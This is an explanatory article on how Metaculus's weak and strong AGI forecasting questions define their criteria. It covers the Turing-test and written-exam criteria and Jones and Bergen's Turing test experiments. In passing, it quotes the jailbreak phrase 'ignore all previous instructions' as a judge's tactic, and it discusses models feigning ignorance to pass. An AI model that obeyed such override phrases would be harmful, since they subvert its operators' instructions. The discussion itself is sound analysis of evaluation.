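# How Metaculus defines the arrival of artificial general intelligence

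## The two Metaculus questions and their wording

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could reason and solve problems across the same wide range of tasks as a human. Since 2020, Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events, has run two questions on when such a machine will arrive. Each answer is a forecast of the date on which somebody first makes public a single AI system able to pass four particular tests. This is narrower than AGI, though people often quote the answers as AGI forecasts. The older question (the weak question) is about the first "weakly general AI system" and opened in January 2020. The newer one (the strong question) is about the first "general AI system" and opened that August. The two questions use different tests, and their forecast dates are some years apart.

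### How a date question works

Metaculus has thousands of regular forecasters and focuses on artificial intelligence, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear risk. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster gives one percentage. On a question about a date, forecasters give a probability distribution by dragging a slider to shape a curve over the permitted range of dates. The area under any stretch of the curve is the probability that the event happens in that stretch.

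Metaculus then combines everyone's curves into a community prediction, a median weighted towards recent forecasts. The date people quote splits the combined curve's probability in half. Next to it, Metaculus shows the quartiles, the two dates that bound the middle half of the probability.

The quartiles matter because the AGI forecasts have been lopsided, which the median alone doesn't show. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post about forecasting sites, gave a median of 2036 for the weak question, with the middle half of the forecast running from 2029 to 2059, or from seven years before the median to 23 years after it. The forecast also included about a 10% chance of arrival within a few years and another 10% chance of a wait of more than a century.

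Every date question has a range, and forecasters can place probability outside it. A 2025 copy of the weak question's page, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), shows 2.3% of the probability beyond the year 2200, where the range ends. There is no separate option for "never", so a forecaster who thinks that no system will ever pass the four tests also has to put that probability beyond 2200. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that if the answer falls outside the range, the site scores the forecast as it would for a yes-or-no question, using the probability the forecaster had placed beyond that edge.

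Metaculus scores forecasts only when it resolves a question, meaning that it settles the question with an answer. The scores are based on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance of the event before 2030 and a 40% chance of it later, entering those numbers gives her an expected score of 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or about −0.67. Exaggerating to 80% and 20% lowers it to 0.6 × ln 0.8 + 0.4 × ln 0.2, or about −0.78. Any other departure from her beliefs would also lower her expected score, and the same is true when the forecast is a whole probability curve. Metaculus therefore tells its users that they will score best by predicting what they really think the probability is.

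A forecaster's score depends on the date at which some system meets the written conditions, whatever the question's title suggests. A forecaster who considers the four tests a poor stand-in for AGI still has every reason to forecast when a system will pass them.

### Why AGI needs an operationalization

Forecasts can't be scored without written conditions. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for people who draft technical forecasting questions, lists ambiguity as the first way a question can fail and gives "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term. The remedy is an operationalization, which replaces the term with a set of conditions that people can check.

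*If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists many competing definitions of advanced AI. They include the automation of some fraction of the mental work that people did in 2020, and several definitions each of AGI, human-level AI and transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). Two people who both expect "AGI in ten years" may therefore have quite different events in mind, and may not find out until one of the events has happened. A Metaculus question removes this confusion by specifying tests, but someone has to choose them, and everyone else then forecasts when AI will pass that person's tests.

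### The weak question

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of Metaculus whom the site lists only by his first name, opened the weak question on 18 January 2020. Its title at the time included the phrase "first Artificial General Intelligence system".

Aguirre began the original text of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* with the disagreement among experts. In one survey he cited, half of the AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth thought the chance would not reach 50% until 2100 or later. In a second survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 2040 to well past 2100. Aguirre hoped the Metaculus crowd could narrow such ranges.

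Aguirre acknowledged that AGI is hard to define. Metaculus already had a question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which depended on one demanding conversation test. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, expert interviewers exchange text with a real scientist and an AI posing as one, and try to tell which is which. For the new question, Aguirre wanted a definition that "connects more closely with established benchmarks", meaning tests that AI researchers already used to compare systems. He added that this set an "arguably somewhat lower bar".

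The question's writer conceded from the start, in the body text but not the title, that passing his tests was probably easier than matching a human expert in conversation. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported on 12 April 2022 that Metaculus expected the first AGI to become publicly known in 2036, and noted only in a footnote that the criteria might not be quite what people typically mean by the term. Ryan Carey replied that readers should be careful, because the question required one system to do four tasks that were "already almost solved", and doing them would not be enough to automate all human work. Carey was right that the tasks fell short of automating all human work, but he was at least hasty in calling them almost solved, since the question was still open more than four years later.

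Metaculus changed the title some time between that exchange and January 2023, when Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) reposted the question under its current title. Neither the old nor the new wording includes an explanation, so the reason has to be inferred. The most likely reason is that the old title misled people in the way Leong's post illustrates. By then the site also had the strong question, and two questions about the "first" AGI with different tests would have been hard to tell apart.

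A March 2023 copy of Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) replaces the phrase "an artificial general intelligence" with "AI system" and omits the passage about established benchmarks and the lower bar. The four tests are the same, word for word. Forecasters who had entered a date for "AGI" in 2021 and left it in place then had the same date for "weakly general AI", although nothing that could affect their score had changed.

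### The strong question

Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, wrote the second Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It opened on 23 August 2020, seven months after Aguirre's. Barnett kept Aguirre's format, in which a single system must pass four tests and the answer is the date that system is publicly described, but the tests are his own. A copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, under the same title, reproduces them in full.

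The differences between the two lists suggest what Barnett found missing from the weak question. His question adds a physical task, in which a robot must build a complicated model car. It replaces the weak question's school mathematics test with questions from many fields of expertise, and it adds a separate test of programming problems like those employers set in interviews. Both questions include a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, but Barnett's is an adversarial version that lasts two hours, with judges instructed to ask hard questions and unmask the machine.

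The eight criteria, in paraphrase, are as follows. The wording of the expert-knowledge criterion is the earlier one, which has changed since.

| Question | Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot contest's award for passing as human in typed conversation |
| Weak | Language understanding | Score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge (deciding what an ambiguous pronoun refers to), such as Winogrande, or on a comparable set where people also reach 90% |
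| Weak | School mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of that year's human students (600 points in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admission exam, from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
| Weak | Video game | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours' worth of real-time play |
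| Strong | Conversation | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio; one well-designed demonstration is enough |
| Strong | Robotics | Given suitable actuators and instructions written for people, assemble by itself a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 as sold around 2021, or an equivalent; one demonstration is enough |
| Strong | Expert knowledge | Answer at least 75% correctly in every subject, and 90% on average across subjects, in the question-and-answer dataset of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
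| Strong | Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark, with one attempt at each and no picking of the best of several |

Each question has four criteria, and a single "unified" system must meet all of them, so four specialised programs under one label would not count.

Aguirre and Barnett also set different human standards for their criteria. Aguirre's weak criteria are meant to be "easily completable by a typical college-educated human", which is true of all of them except perhaps the SAT. It requires a 75th-percentile score, which three quarters of the students who take the test don't reach, though most of them are still at school and a graduate might do better. Barnett required only that his criteria be "completable by at least some humans".

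His phrase may mean that for each test, some people could pass it, or that some people could pass all four. The first claim is easy to believe. The second requires people who are strong in every subject of a very broad exam, program at a professional level and can also assemble an intricate model kit, and such people are rare, if they exist at all. On the first reading, the strong question requires one machine to have a combination of skills that perhaps no single person has, which is much more than "human-level" suggests.

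Despite the labels "weak" and "strong", a system that passes the strong question's tests would not necessarily pass the weak question's, so the strong question could in principle resolve first. A machine that passed Barnett's conversation test would surely pass Aguirre's, and probably the pronoun puzzles too. But the strong question doesn't involve playing a video game, learning anything within a limited number of hours of practice, or taking exams that were largely absent from the training data.

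An odd feature of the forecasts fits this. Copies of the two Metaculus pages from 2025 show 1.4% of the probability falling after 2199 for the strong question and 2.3% for the weak one. If the weak tests were simply an easier version of the strong ones, the strong question should have the larger percentage. The difference is small, though, the two questions may have drawn different forecasters, and a few careless forecasts could have produced it.

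### Where the forecasts stand

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus listed a median forecast of 3 September 2027 for the weak question, from about 1,800 forecasters, with the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The median for the strong question was 8 November 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters, with the middle half between 26 March 2028 and October 2036. Neither question had resolved, and no report of a resolution had appeared by 4 December 2026.

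The first date in the weak question's middle half was already a month in the past. The crowd was giving about a one-in-four chance that the event had happened before that date, even though the question was still open. This can be reasonable because the answer to the question is the day on which a system and its abilities became public, even if the verdict that it qualifies comes later. A forecaster can therefore believe that a qualifying system is already out and that nobody has yet checked it against the list. Some of that probability may also come from old forecasts that people never revised.

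The two medians are a little over three years apart. The gap was wider a year earlier, at the end of October 2025, when Anthony Aguirre's question page showed October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for the strong one. It narrowed only because the strong median moved earlier. The weak median also moved earlier, by about six weeks, which by itself would have widened the gap. The medians did not move steadily over the year. In late July 2026, the site's list had August 2028 for the weak question and October 2032 for the strong one.

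The median can jump without any forecaster changing their mind. When the weak median fell by six years in the spring of 2022, Basil Halperin pointed out in the comments on Leong's post that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 within a month. Newcomers who expected AGI sooner could have moved the median by themselves. Another commenter was unsure whether the newcomers had thought about the recent research papers or had simply followed the crowd, given that no money was at stake and the answer was so far away.

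The choice of tests also affects other forecasts. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between the creation of "(weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2026, the median answer from 357 forecasters was 28.1 months. If the tests for weak AGI are easier to pass, the interval starts earlier and is longer, even if AI advances at the same pace.

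## The Turing test criteria

The Turing test is the only kind of test in both bundles. The idea comes from a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. A human judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person (often called a confederate) and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which.

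Turing suggested five minutes of questioning but left most other details open, including whether the judges should be experts. Anyone who bases a forecasting question on a Turing test therefore has to decide who the judges are, how long they have, which humans the machine is compared with, and how many judges it must fool. Aguirre left these decisions to an existing contest, while Barnett made them himself in 2020 and again in 2022.

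### The Loebner silver medal

The weak question requires a system that can reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The criterion does not specify the test's length, judges or pass mark, so these have to come from the contest.

The Loebner Prize was a chatbot competition that Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, launched in 1990. Each year the judges gave a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars to the program they found most humanlike. Loebner also offered two larger prizes, which nobody ever won. The silver medal came with $25,000. The gold medal came with $100,000 and was for a program that could pass as human with sound and images as well as text.

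In its last years as a true Turing test, the Loebner Prize final had four judges, four programs, four human confederates and four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one program and one human side by side for 25 minutes and then decided which was the human. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges.

Accounts of the threshold for the Loebner Prize's silver medal conflict. According to the International Herald Tribune (2001), a program had to fool half the judges. But in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*, one of the four judges from the 2014 final wrote that a program had to convince three of them. Judges had five minutes for each pair in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes from 2010. In 2013 all four judges were professors, while the 2014 panel included the television presenter James May. The best-known near miss came in 2008, when the program Elbot fooled three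 of twelve judges.

The organisers held the last final of this kind in September 2018. In 2019 they used no human confederates, and members of the public chatted for four days with what they knew were programs. The contest then ended. When Aguirre opened the weak question in January 2020, the organisers of the contest he referred to had already abandoned the format on which his criterion depends.

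The criterion can still be met without the Loebner Prize, because the words "of the type" allow a similar test held elsewhere. (A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), did depend on the medal itself, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous.) But if the contest were still running, judges with no connection to Metaculus would give a verdict every year under published rules. Now somebody has to organise and pay for a suitable test, and Metaculus staff have to decide whether it is similar enough. Forecasters have to guess what the staff will decide, including whether two judges out of four would be enough.

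The administrators' one clue to the criterion's meaning is their conclusion that it requires "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges", as opposed to judges with little or no knowledge of the field. They based this on the fact that Loebner judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, the pronoun puzzles that also appear elsewhere in the weak question's criteria. Some of the real finals seem to have applied a looser standard.

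*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is the hardest of the weak question's four tests because it is the only one with an opponent. Contestants qualified for the final by answering 20 fixed questions, and the writer thought a suitably fine-tuned GPT-4 could probably do that as well as a person. In the final, however, a judge who finds a weak point can keep asking about it. In the writer's experience, even an unpractised judge could usually identify a bot in two minutes.

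### What "reliably" requires

If each judge independently picks the program over the human with probability *p*, the program fools at least two of four judges with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − 4*p*(1 − *p*)³.

Judges cannot tell a perfect mimic from a person, so they can only guess. This makes *p* one half, and the four verdicts can fall in 16 equally likely ways. In one of these the program fools nobody, and in four it fools exactly one judge. In the other 11 it fools at least two judges and wins the medal. A perfect mimic therefore wins about 69% of contests and loses the rest through bad luck.

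The table shows the same calculation for other values of *p*. Apart from the 50% for a perfect mimic, the values come from experiments described below.

| How often a judge picks the program as the human | Chance of fooling at least two of four | Chance of fooling at least three of four |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s) | 23% | 4% |
| 36% (GPT-4.5 with a basic prompt) | 45% | 14% |
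| 50% (a perfect mimic) | 69% | 31% |
| 59% (GPT-5 playing a character) | 81% | 46% |
| 73% (GPT-4.5 playing a character) | 94% | 70% |

A single contest is weak evidence. A chatbot from the 1960s would have nearly a one-in-four chance of winning silver, and a program indistinguishable from a human would often miss it. If the threshold is three judges, the indistinguishable program would fail more than two thirds of the time.

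If "reliably" means that the system would win nearly every contest it entered, the criterion is stricter than what Turing asked for. To win 19 contests out of 20 under the two-judge rule, a system would need judges to pick it about 75% of the time, so it would have to seem considerably more human than its human opponents.

It could also mean that the system fools at least half of the judges in the long run. A perfect mimic would fool exactly half of them on average, so adding judges does not help it pass. With 100 judges, its chance of fooling at least half of them is only 54%. A sensible test of this kind needs some margin for chance, and neither the weak question nor the Loebner rules specify one.

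### Barnett's two-hour test and his 2022 revision

Barnett's 2020 criterion, reproduced on Manifold, doesn't depend on any contest. Besides the two-hour length and the freedom to send images and audio, it requires that the judges' questions favour the human participants and that the Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed.

The criterion doesn't specify a pass mark, the number of judges, whether they need any expertise, or who the human participants are. It also requires a system that can "reliably" pass, yet accepts one pass as proof. If each judge has a 23% chance of taking ELIZA for a human, and fooling two of four judges counts as a pass, someone who ran ELIZA through ten contests would have a better than 90% chance of at least one pass to report. The administrators would need to ask how many attempts came before the successful one.

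Barnett addressed most of these gaps in a separate question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which opened on 19 July of that year. He defined each word in the title:

- A *long* test is one in which the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- In an *informed* test, every judge and every human confederate has an expert-level understanding of current AI and, in particular, of the ways in which it fails.
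- An *adversarial* test is one in which the judges do their best to expose the AI and the confederates do their best to show that they are human.

The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the confederates. The test can take any format that allows communication in natural language, so images and audio are optional. Metaculus administrators try to exclude tests with cheating or conflicts of interest.

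In a comment on a post that cited his 2020 wording, Barnett then called the older operationalization "out of date". He described the new question as a more thorough and clearer definition of AGI. The new question has no robot, exam or programming test, so he apparently thought one sufficiently hard conversation could replace all three. The strong question still has the 2020 wording.

The pass rule is more lenient than it first looks. Barnett's example has five human confederates, and the AI passes if at least half of the judges pick one of them as the likeliest impostor. Judges guessing at random would pick the AI one time in six. The AI can pass even if half of the judges pick it, which is three times the rate for a perfect mimic. With only one confederate, the rule requires the AI to fool half the judges, as in the Loebner test.

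This standard makes sense if the aim is to test whether a machine can pass for some human, since real people also vary in how human they seem in conversation. The test is difficult because it lasts two hours and the opponents are experts. However, Barnett did not specify that each judge gets two hours, so eight judges questioning the AI for 15 minutes each, one after another, would arguably satisfy the definition.

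In October 2025, the Metaculus estimate for this test, based on 175 forecasters, was May 2029, about four years earlier than the strong question's median at the time. If the two groups of forecasters broadly agreed, they expected AI to pass the conversation test, even with expert judges, before at least one of the strong question's other tests.

Another proposed standard is a bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on Long Bets, a site for public wagers. The bet is on whether a machine will pass a Turing test before 2030, and in October 2025 the Metaculus forecast was an 85% chance that one would. Manifold's *AGI When?* is a prediction market on the year in which a system capable of passing a high-quality, adversarial Turing test exists. It refers traders to both the bet and Barnett's 2022 question for suitable criteria. Like Barnett's question, the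 market uses a Turing test alone as its stand-in for AGI.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The best evidence on how current systems do comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported two experiments with five-minute conversations. The version published in PNAS, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a third with 15-minute conversations.

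The study used Turing's three-party arrangement, in which a judge types to a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen and then picks the human. The judge can compare the two directly and knows that exactly one is a machine. Many earlier studies used an easier version, in which the judge talks to one party and decides whether it is human. In one of these, judges took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time. Older language models did badly in the three-party version, where judges identified them more than 90% of the time.

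The five-minute experiments involved 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and a little over four minutes.

The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying enough attention to catch a weak imitator. All the language models received a basic prompt, which told them they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human. It also contained recent news and some facts the human participants would know. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also played rounds with a longer "persona" prompt, which told them to act like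 an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

With the persona prompt, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa 56% of the time. With the basic prompt, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. Judges picked GPT-4o, which had only the basic prompt, 21% of the time and ELIZA 23% of the time.

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if judges were not significantly better than chance at identifying the human. This allows for random variation, which a fixed 50% threshold does not, but it also makes passing easier in a small experiment. On Prolific, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt as the human in 32 of 76 games (42%), which was not significantly below half, so it passed. Among undergraduates, the same setup scored 28% and clearly failed. The persona version's 73% result doesn't have this weakness, because it was significantly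 above half in both groups.

For the longer experiment, Jones and Bergen had 205 people recruited through Prolific play 396 games. Every game lasted the full 15 minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

LLaMa is the only language model that played in both versions. Judges picked it as the human 65% of the time in the five-minute games on Prolific, and its score fell by nine points when the games were three times as long. The extra time may have helped the judges, but the drop is small enough to be chance. GPT-5's lower score can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's because the models differ.

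### How the experiments compare with the definitions

The table sets the three definitions beside what Jones and Bergen did.

| | Weak question | Strong question | Barnett's 2022 test | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 25 minutes per pair in the last Loebner finals | Two hours | At least two consecutive hours | 5 or 15 minutes per pair |
| Medium | Text | Text, images and audio | Any that allows natural language | Text |
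| Judges | "Reasonably well informed", on the administrators' reading | Told to ask hard questions and expose the machine | Experts on current AI and its failures | Students and paid online participants |
| Human confederates | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Experts on current AI, trying to show that they are human | Other participants, trying to show that they are human |
| Pass mark | Half of the judges, or three out of four by one account | Nothing specified | Half of the judges rate the AI above at least a fifth of the confederates | Judges not significantly better than chance |

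The experiments come closest to meeting the weak question's criteria. They use the same split screen and typed conversation as a Loebner final, and the 15-minute version is longer than the 2008 and 2009 finals. With a 73% rate, GPT-4.5 would very probably have fooled two judges out of four, though it would have been less likely to fool three. However, the experiments lack well-informed judges.

It's hard to know how much difference such judges would make. Jones and Bergen found no link between judges' accuracy and their self-reported knowledge of language models or how often they used chatbots. But few participants are likely to have known the subject as well as a researcher does. The most accurate judges either typed something strange or tried a "jailbreak", an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model drop its role. Few judges did either. A panel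 that had read Jones and Bergen's paper would not spend its 25 minutes on small talk, which came up in 61% of games, while questions that tested knowledge or reasoning came up in 12%.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who tried the public version of the test gave an example of better questioning. He asked both parties how many words were in his sentence, which had nine. The AI answered eight and kept that answer when he asked whether it was sure. The human said nine and seemed baffled by the follow-up. This is only one game, perhaps against one of the weaker models, and a model that could work through the count before replying might have got it right. But the question took seconds, and a prepared judge could bring a list of similar ones.

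The strong question and Barnett's 2022 test are much further away. Both tests last two hours, eight times as long as the longest experiment. The strong question also requires images and audio, which Jones and Bergen didn't use, and the 2022 test requires experts on both sides of the conversation. A model that can sustain a character for 22 messages may not be able to do so for several hundred without contradicting something it said an hour earlier.

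Other recent studies do little to fill this gap. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked participants to tell human group discussions from AI-generated ones, and the length of a discussion did not significantly affect their success. But the discussions were already finished, so participants could not ask questions, which is the main thing extra time allows a judge to do. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), members of the public and GPT models judged written answers from humans and from GPT-4 or GPT-5. The public judges came from Prolific, as many of Jones and Bergen's did.

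In May 2026, Jones and Bergen listed tests lasting an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology as judges, as future work. No published experiment seems to have combined the two since. The strong question's conversation test is therefore largely untried rather than failed. For the weak question, the result is close enough that a well-run 25-minute contest with informed judges could settle the matter in an afternoon.

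### Does the test measure intelligence or humanlikeness?

A machine can fail a Turing test by being too capable. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal five times, gave the example of asking for the population of Norway. A program that replies with the exact figure looks like a machine, while "no idea" sounds more human but is less useful. A system that knows far more than any person must hide most of what it knows to pass.

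Jones and Bergen's results support this objection. Judges who picked a witness as human because it didn't know something were among the most likely to be right. The reasons judges gave were mostly about writing style and the flow of the conversation, and much less about knowledge or reasoning. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was told to act like a shy young person who uses slang, though its abilities were the same with either prompt. With its basic prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He and Jones point out that judges can only compare a witness with their own idea of how people behave, which helps explain how a machine could be judged human more often than real people.

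Jones and Bergen reply that a machine can't pass on superficial tricks alone, because in a three-party test judges have to find it more human than a real person about half the time. This is a fair answer to the charge that judges are gullible, but it doesn't show that the machine needed much intelligence, since it only has to be good at small talk if that is what most judges make.

What the test measures depends on the questions the judges ask. A judge who follows Barnett's instructions and asks hard questions for two hours can look for anything a person can do and the machine can't, from counting words to remembering a remark from the first few minutes. To pass, a system would need a broad range of ordinary human abilities and would also have to imitate a person convincingly. Passing would then be good evidence of ability, at least up to the level of the human confederates, but failing would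 be very weak evidence of inability, since the system might have failed only because it answered too quickly or knew too much.

Hiding a bot's abilities may also take little work. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* speculated in 2023 that fine-tuning, or perhaps just a good prompt, could stop an otherwise convincing bot from showing too much ability. Jones and Bergen have since shown that a persona prompt alone can make a large difference. But companies have little commercial reason to make an assistant feign ignorance, so a Metaculus question could stay open for a while after the necessary abilities exist.

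Aguirre's standard is that a typical college-educated person could easily meet the weak criteria, but a typical person does not reliably pass a Turing test against a good enough imitator. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, human participants persuaded the judge that they were human only 27% of the time when their opponent was GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt.

The other common objection is that a judge can identify the AI by asking for something that AI companies train their models to refuse. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the example of asking how to make chemical weapons, to which a model, however intelligent, will respond with a stiff lecture about its principles. Another commenter thought the Metaculus dates were far too early for this reason, since judges would have an easy way to win for as long as companies kept those restrictions.

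People refuse such requests too, and most couldn't answer them anyway, so it is the lecture that gives the model away. A model playing an introverted teenager could instead say that it has no idea and ask why anyone would want to know. The experiments offer weak evidence that this kind of probing is less decisive than it sounds. Prolific participants were more likely than the undergraduates to ask witnesses to say something taboo, yet they were worse at spotting the machine overall. However, the two groups differed in other ways, and none of the judges was an expert.

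A determined judge could still find requests that an ordinary person would readily grant and a restricted model would refuse, such as repeating a crude joke. Barnett's instructions for the strong question allow this, since the judges are supposed to ask questions that favour the humans. But the restrictions come from training, and developers can loosen them for a test. Meta has published LLaMa's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so outside researchers could retrain it without the company's help. The refusals are therefore an obstacle to entering today's commercial chatbots unchanged, but they don't prevent someone from building a system that would pass.

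## The written exam criteria

Four of the eight criteria are written exams, two in each bundle. Each exam has a numerical pass mark and is marked with an answer key or automatic checks, so it needs no judges. AI systems have probably met at least three of the four criteria. The results are hard to interpret because some of the answer keys contain errors and models may have seen the questions in training. Two of the criteria are also easier now than when forecasters first read them.

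### Winograd schemas

The weak question includes pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "big" to "small" reverses the answer. The grammar is the same either way, so researchers hoped a program would need common sense about how the world works to choose correctly.

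By 2019 language models were scoring over 90% on the original set of schemas, but few people thought they had acquired common sense. *WinoGrande* (2019), the weak question's example dataset, was an attempt to build a version without shortcuts. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 sentences with a blank in place of the pronoun, and other workers checked that people found them clear.

*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes how the researchers then filtered the sentences by machine. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data, predicted the right answer from those numbers. If more than 75% of them were correct on a sentence, it became a candidate for removal, because it probably contained an accidental clue, such as a word that tends to go with the right answer. After several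 rounds, 12,282 sentences were left, including 1,267 for validation and 1,767 for the final test.

People answer 94% of Winogrande questions correctly, and the best model in 2019 scored 79.1%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that UNICORN, a model trained on collections of common-sense questions, later scored 91.2%, above the weak question's 90% threshold.

General-purpose models took longer. The highest score listed in *WinoWhat* (2025) is GPT-4's 87.5%, from 2023. On the validation set, that would be about 1,109 correct answers, 32 short of the pass mark. AI companies now rarely publish Winogrande scores, but it would be surprising if the models of 2026 couldn't pass.

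People often assume that this criterion was met earlier than it was. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, circulated a list in March 2026 that credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test and GPT-4 with passing the SAT. If Winogrande is the measure, the claim about GPT-3 is almost certainly wrong, since GPT-4 was much stronger and still fell short.

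### SAT mathematics

Scores on the SAT's mathematics section run from 200 to 800, so the required 600 or so is two thirds of the way up the scale. Most questions are multiple choice. In a typical one, the test-taker might have to find a plumber's hourly rate ($25) from a graph of charges that rise from $40 for the visit alone to $165 for a visit with five hours of work.

Working from page images was an obstacle in 2020 because the leading language models accepted only text. A system had to read the print, interpret the graphs and then do the mathematics.

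GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics, around the 89th percentile, according to OpenAI's March 2023 technical report. OpenAI supplied the questions as text and added images only where a question needed one, so this wasn't quite the test that Aguirre described. But models that accept images can now easily read a printed page, and GPT-4 scored well above 600, so there is little doubt that models have the ability, although nobody seems to have published a run under exactly the weak question's conditions.

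### The MMLU questions

The strong question measures expert knowledge with the MMLU dataset, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free sources online. The professional psychology questions, for instance, come from practice material for the American psychologist licensing exam.

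One of the physics questions asks how the acceleration of a ball thrown downwards, just after it leaves the hand, differs from that of a dropped ball. Without air resistance, the accelerations are the same, because gravity accelerates both balls at 9.8 metres per second squared.

The strong question's pass mark of 90% is about what Hendrycks and his colleagues estimated that experts would score, each in their own field. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and GPT-3, the best model in the study, scored about 44%. A system that averages 90% would therefore do about as well overall as a group of experts who each answered only the questions in their own field.

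Scores rose quickly. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* asked for the best score on a series of dates, and one of them resolved at 86.4%, GPT-4's score. The crowd's median forecast had been 86.6%. In 2024 OpenAI reported about 92% for its model o1, which is above the average score the criteria require.

The criterion uses the mean "across all tasks", which presumably counts each subject equally. Companies often publish averages that count each question equally instead, which makes professional law about a tenth of the score rather than 1/57. The difference matters only for a system that scores close to 90%.

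### Interview-level programming problems

The strong question's other exam comes from *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021). APPS contains 10,000 programming problems from websites such as Codeforces and Kattis, where programmers practise and compete. It divides them into introductory, interview and competition levels based on each site's difficulty ratings. For example, a Kattis problem rated between 3 and 5 is interview-level. There are 5,000 interview-level problems, 3,000 of them in the test set.

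A typical problem of this kind is to compute a researcher's h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of her papers have at least *h* citations each. If her papers have 9, 7, 6, 2 and 1 citations, the answer is 3. The system writes a program, and a computer runs it on inputs whose correct outputs are known. APPS has 131,777 of these test cases, or about 13 per problem.

"Strict accuracy" is the share of problems on which the program passes every test case. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its early programming model Codex, contrasts it with a more lenient measure that gives credit for each test case passed. A program that finds the right answer too slowly also fails, as it would in a programming competition.

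The limit of one attempt, called "top-1" in the strong question, makes a large difference to a system's score. A system with a 50% chance of writing a correct program for each problem would score about 50%. If it could write five programs independently and somebody picked out the best, it would score 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

What counts as an attempt is less clear. The problem descriptions usually include three worked examples, so a modern system could write a program, run it on the examples, correct its mistakes and submit only the final version. Barnett's wording can be read as allowing or excluding this, and the choice of reading could change the score considerably.

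In 2021 the models were far below 90%. The best one in the original APPS paper solved fewer than 1% of the interview-level problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), from the AI company DeepMind, reported that a small version of its system beat Codex at the interview and competition levels, but its scores were still low. Since then companies have moved to newer programming tests, and no recent top-1 score on the interview-level problems seems to have been published. Today's models do much harder programming work, so they may well pass. Of the four exams, this is the only one with no published result near the pass mark.

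### How errors in the answer key limit the score
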